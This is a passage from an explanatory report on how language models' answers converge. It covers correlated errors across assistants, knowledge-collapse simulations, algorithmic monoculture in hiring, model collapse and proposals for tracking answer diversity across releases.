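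With ten other users, the loss ranges from 73% to 96%. These percentages are much less reliable than the comparisons of diversity. The formula treats excess similarity as the chance that two people's work will clash, but a similarity of 0.60 between human slogans doesn't mean that 60% of them are duplicates. The formula also implies that even a tiny excess eventually destroys all the value if enough people use the model. Finally, the method doesn't account for users selecting and editing what a model suggests.

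### Asking several assistants

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer can ask two others, but this helps less if their mistakes tend to coincide. Suppose *n* assistants estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent estimates. If *r* is 0, three assistants count as three. If *r* is 0.8, they count as 1.15, so the user has gained very little from the other two.

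The One-Word Census can't supply a value for *r*, because its prompts have no single right answer, but it does show how often assistants make the same choice. Toyota made up 94% of the car brands that models named. If three assistants each chose it independently at that rate, all three would name it 83% of the time. Trying an obscure model wouldn't usually change the most common answer either. Parikh compared the 87 models from major labs with the other 18, and the two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

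Recommendations can be just as concentrated as answers to a request to name a car brand. In the travel test, 300 requests for a destination produced only two answers. Many travellers might therefore hear the same two suggestions from one assistant, though the test did not measure whether they would follow them. For matters of taste, a user who wants real alternatives will probably do better to ask one assistant for a long list than to ask three for one recommendation each.

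### Repeated answers as evidence of truth

Some methods for detecting a model's mistakes involve asking it the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. One way to measure the disagreement is to sort the answers into groups and calculate the entropy of the groups. These methods work only if the model gives varied answers when it doesn't know the correct one.

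Liu's *The Alignment Tax* shows why post-training can undermine such methods. All ten answers fell into one group far more often for the assistant version of Qwen3-14B than for its base version. When that happens, the entropy is zero whether the answer is true or false, so it can't help a user tell which answers to trust.

Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are right if the model often repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and gives ten matching answers on 90% of those. If it also gives ten matching answers on 10% of the questions it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right 95% of the time. If post-training raises that 10% to 60%, a unanimous answer is right only 78% of the time, even though the model is as accurate as before. Majority voting also relies on agreement between answers, so it has the same weakness.

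The grouping method can also fail in the opposite direction. Liu grouped answers by their wording, which splits longer answers into more groups. Ten long answers that make the same claim in different words could therefore look like uncertainty.

A model's token probabilities can reveal differences that a few samples miss. If a model gives one answer a probability of 97%, ten samples will all return that answer about 74% of the time, and at 99.99% they almost always will, so ten identical replies can't distinguish the two cases. The probabilities measure how strongly the model favours an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true.

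## What could concentrated answers do to society?

Most predictions about how concentrated answers could affect society come from mathematical models and simulations. Researchers have observed some of the conditions that could lead to these effects, such as different language models making the same mistakes. But there is little direct evidence that language models have narrowed what a whole population knows or believes.

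### A simulation of knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is a gradual narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth finding out. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated how cheap AI answers could cause it. The simulation treats knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.

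In each round, 25 people choose whether and how to learn. They can pay full price for a random sample from the whole distribution, which stands for something like reading a book or searching an archive. Or they can pay less for an AI sample, which always comes from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. In a normal distribution, that limit leaves out about 45% of what there is to know. The 100 most recent samples, from both sources, form the public's picture of knowledge.

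People earn more when their sample moves the public picture closer to the truth. Rare knowledge becomes more valuable when others neglect it, which could prevent a collapse if people notice in time. But they judge each source only by what it earned in recent rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation also assumes that the public picture covers everything worth knowing. The AI's range narrows to match, so each generation can lose more of the tails.

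Peterson measured the gap between the public picture and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Price of an AI sample | Distance from the truth after nine generations |
|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 |
| 20% lower | 0.22 |
| 50% lower | 0.40 |

The paper describes the last distance as 3.2 times the first, but these figures give a ratio of about 4.4.

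The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without new generations, the public picture loses some of its tails and then stays stable. The effect is minimal if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, or about 95% of a normal distribution. It is also smaller when people learn the value of each source faster.

These numbers are not forecasts. Peterson calls the bell curve a metaphor, and the simulation doesn't use measurements of how much real assistants leave out or how quickly people notice. The simulated AI's range also never widens, whereas Wright and colleagues found that newer models in three of four families mention a wider range of facts.

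### When people stop learning for themselves

Knowledge could also collapse even if answers don't become concentrated. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which good personal advice can cause this. In the model, people who study gain both general and personal knowledge. For example, someone who studies investing learns how bonds and shares work, and also works out how much risk they can accept. Some of the general knowledge spreads to other people, but nobody considers that benefit when deciding how much to study.

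If an AI gives accurate personal advice, people have less reason to study. They then add less to the shared stock of general knowledge, and a smaller stock makes studying less useful for the next group. If people's effort responds strongly enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in this model. Deliberately making the AI's advice less precise can also help.

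*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of this kind of model, accepts the risk as real but points out that the result depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, which the model's developers did not measure. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this with an extension in which AI produces some knowledge of its own. In that extension, the economy can still reach the low-knowledge state, but some general knowledge survives.

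They also cite observations that fit the first steps of the model. Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen as people turn to AI instead. On Wikipedia, reading and writing have declined in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines are evidence that people contribute less to shared sources, but they don't show that the remaining contributions cover a narrower range.

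### Whose knowledge appears in the answers?

A model can mention many facts and still leave out what people in a particular country know about their own history. Wright and colleagues tested this by matching models' claims about historical events and public figures with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English edition significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local edition significantly better for none. Claims about American topics matched English Wikipedia better than claims about any other country matched either edition.

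The test used English prompts, so it shows what an English speaker would learn. It also measured the effective number of matching claims, not the share of each article that the models reproduced, so if the English articles were longer, they would have offered more claims to match. Even so, information that exists mainly in other languages is less likely to reach people who rely on these models.

Models from different families differed more in their factual claims than in their one-word answers. Wright and colleagues compared the most diverse model from each family and found large differences between their claims, so a population that uses several models may see a wider range of facts than a population that uses only one. All the models differed even more from web search results than from each other.

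If a few models supply most people's information, they could affect which topics the public considers important. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes this argument by comparing the models with news media, whose choice of topics can shape political agendas. It adds that a small number of organisations, often private, would hold this influence.

### Opinions and values

Two measurements that Parikh cites suggest that models' opinions are concentrated as well. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 paper by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, found that these opinions clustered around the views of a narrow demographic group. In 2025, a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, showed that different models ranked options nearly identically when they had to choose between them.

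Forced-choice questions can exaggerate agreement, because a model with a slight preference and a model with a strong one will pick the same option. Wright and colleagues also consider multiple-choice tests of opinions unreliable, since models may respond differently when they write freely.

Agreement between models matters because their effects on users' opinions partly cancel out when they push in different directions. Suppose ten equally popular assistants each move their users' opinions by 1 point on some scale. The average shift across all users is 1 point if all ten push the same way, but typically about 0.3 points if each pushes in a random direction. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an AI assistant significantly affected people's opinions, but a short experiment can't show how much opinions have shifted across a population.

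### Why shared systems fail the same people

The risks are easier to quantify when models make decisions about people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend it to systems that are merely similar, for example because they learned from the same data. For *k* systems with failure rates *f₁* to *f_k*, they calculate

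homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / (*f₁* × *f₂* × … × *f_k*)

The denominator is the share that would fail everywhere if the systems made independent errors. In a hypothetical example, three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants.

| Employers' systems | Good applicants whom all three reject | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 1 |
| Partly similar | 5% | 6.25 |
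| Identical | 20% | 25 |

Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in every row, so an audit of one employer could not detect the difference. A good applicant whom one employer rejects will probably succeed elsewhere if the employers use independent systems, but applying elsewhere doesn't help if the systems are identical.

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often on three standard datasets. Building systems on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a simple layer on top of the shared model than when they retrained the whole model.

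*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would probably choose the same wrong option more than 33% of the time.

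The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions. In their simulated market, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had decided independently, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have gotten none. Part of the difference is reasonable, because some applicants are poor matches for the job.

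### Hiring before and after post-training

Post-training seems to increase this kind of agreement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of ten open models simulated choices between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied the applicants' names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant in most trials.

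| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic exclusion, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across eight demographic groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |

If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, the rate would be about 1.1%. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more closely about qualifications, which employers would usually welcome. Post-training also lowered callback rates for applicants over 45 relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The post-trained group systemically excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Judging by the intermediate versions of Olmo, SFT is the likely source of the age bias.

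The 17.3% does not estimate how many people would fail to find work, because all ten models compared each applicant with the same rival and one of the two had to lose. Ten identical models would exclude about half of the applicants on this measure. The profiles were also much simpler than real résumés.

Human employers discriminate too, but less uniformly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of companies accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who faced bias at one company could therefore have a better chance at another. If every company used a model with the same bias, that chance would shrink.

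### Can a better algorithm lead to worse hiring?

Shared algorithms can also hurt employers. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each hire one person. They take turns in a random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Each firm can use its own evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though their combined hires would be better if neither used it.

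An example with three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0, shows how this can happen. Suppose each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for human evaluators and by 0.46 for the more accurate algorithm.

| Method both firms use | Best candidate ranked first | Average total value of the two hires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluators | 57.1% | 12.41 |
| Shared algorithm | 59.8% | 12.36 |

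When two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the second firm repeats any mistake in the ranking. If the firms used separate evaluators, the second might hire a good candidate whom the first overlooked. Still, neither firm can gain by being the only one to give up the algorithm, because its own ranking would be less accurate.

The loss in this example is under 1%, and a sufficiently better algorithm would remove it. If each wrongly ordered pair multiplied the probability by 0.4, the two hires would be worth 12.69 on average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studies, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

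The effects on applicants also depend on what happens after interviews. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer hires one person and each applicant takes one job. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Employers did worst when they all used the same model, and best when they used the newest model from each AI company. In that simulation, greater accuracy outweighed the benefit of more varied models.

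Monoculture also makes applying for more jobs less useful. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This helps applicants who can't send many applications, but does little for those the shared model keeps rejecting.

### Models that learn from model-written text

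Concentrated answers could also become even more concentrated if later models are trained on them. The extreme case is the model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described. Parikh reports that Guo and colleagues, in a separate study, found a loss of diversity in the first generation of models trained on synthetic text. Peterson notes that the loss affected vocabulary, meaning and grammar.

Human text can limit this process. In an invented example, 40% of human metaphors about time use a river, and training doubles the odds of the most common image. The first model, trained on human text, uses a river 57% of the time. If each later model learns only from the one before, the share rises to 73%, then 84%, and eventually approaches 100%. If half of the training text is always human, the share settles at about 72%, which is still much higher than the 40% among people.

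Peterson cites a study in which small amounts of synthetic data damaged an image model, which then had trouble recovering even when it trained on real data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models reduces this kind of damage.

The loop doesn't require retraining. A model that searches the web can find text it wrote earlier and repeat it, a risk that *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies in simulations. People can also put the model's answers back on the web. For example, a writer might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about its suggestions. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote every sentence.

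### Is human language changing?

It is harder to show that people's own language has changed. Wright and colleagues cite *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), by Sourati and colleagues, as evidence that models use a limited vocabulary and a narrow range of styles. Publishing text that such models wrote or edited can make public writing more uniform even if nobody's own way of writing has changed.

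An experiment that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike, and that the writers were worse at remembering their own arguments. This is evidence about assisted writing, but a lasting change in human language would have to appear in speech or in text that people wrote without a model. Researchers would also need to separate it from other changes over the same years, such as new topics and websites.

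### How much of this is new?

Human culture was already concentrated, and similar worries are old. Peterson mentions Plato's *Phaedrus*, which discusses whether reading would harm memory and wisdom, and the twelfth-century scholar Yeh Meng-te, who blamed books for declining scholarship and repeated errors. When television had only a few channels, critics feared it would make everyone alike. People also lost languages, crafts and religious traditions long before AI.

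Search engines can have a similar effect. *RAG Collapse* notes that writers who rely on Google's top results also end up repeating the same sources. AI makes this repetition much easier, but the harm it adds is the difference between what people read now and what they would have read without it. Comparing models with a perfectly varied culture would overstate that harm.

Models' answers are more concentrated than human text, at least when the answers are one word long. Parikh calculates that if models chose among their existing answers in proportion to how common the words are, their favourite would take an average of 12% of answers, but it takes 63%. Word frequency doesn't measure how often people would choose each answer, though, and Parikh says the comparison with American students is not a matched experiment. The hiring simulations also lack a direct human comparison, because no large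 group of independent recruiters assessed the same applications.

Estimating effects on a population would also require data on how many people use each model, what they ask and whether they act on the answers. The Census gives every model equal weight regardless of how many users it has, so its results describe the answers available, which may differ from the answers most people see.

### Tracking diversity from release to release

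Developers routinely publish scores for what new models can do, but Parikh wrote in October 2026 that the release process apparently doesn't track how much the range of answers has narrowed. Companies may test for this privately. Regulators have begun to require audits of individual hiring systems, as New York City does under its Local Law 144, but according to Kim and colleagues, researchers have done little work on errors that several companies' systems share.

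Measuring shared errors needn't be expensive. Kim and colleagues point out that many benchmarks already test every model on the same questions, so the organisations that run them could publish how often models make the same mistakes. Bone and colleagues propose that central regulators run standard audits across employers, because no single firm can see whether other firms share its biases. They also suggest that developers create their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets.

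For open questions, Parikh proposes that researchers run a fixed public test on every release and archive all the replies. Answers to the Census prompts seem stable enough for this. When Parikh repeated 31 of the prompts on 41 models after about three months, the overall distribution of answers differed hardly more than two random halves of the same data would. The most common answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects. A large change in a new release would therefore be unlikely to be random variation.

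A public test could also affect what it measures. Parikh predicts that models released after the Census will give more varied answers, or answer "serendipity" less often, than the earlier trend suggests. But a developer could train a model to give unusual answers to the 96 known prompts without widening its range elsewhere. Regularly adding some unpublished prompts would help reveal this, while the fixed prompts would keep results comparable over time. The current test is only in English, and Parikh suggests versions in other languages to find out whether the frequent answers "oak" and "serendipity" come from the models themselves or from English-language data.

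Researchers can't run a new test on a model that is no longer available. Three of the 105 models have results for only 31 of the 96 categories, and most of the replies missing from the Census are for models that were no longer on OpenRouter when Parikh added the other prompts. Researchers can still run models with public weights on their own computers, but commercial models can disappear completely. The only company response Parikh cites is Anthropic's 2025 commitments on preserving old models. An archive of replies would protect part of the record, but it would cover only the prompts that someone had thought to run while the model was still available.
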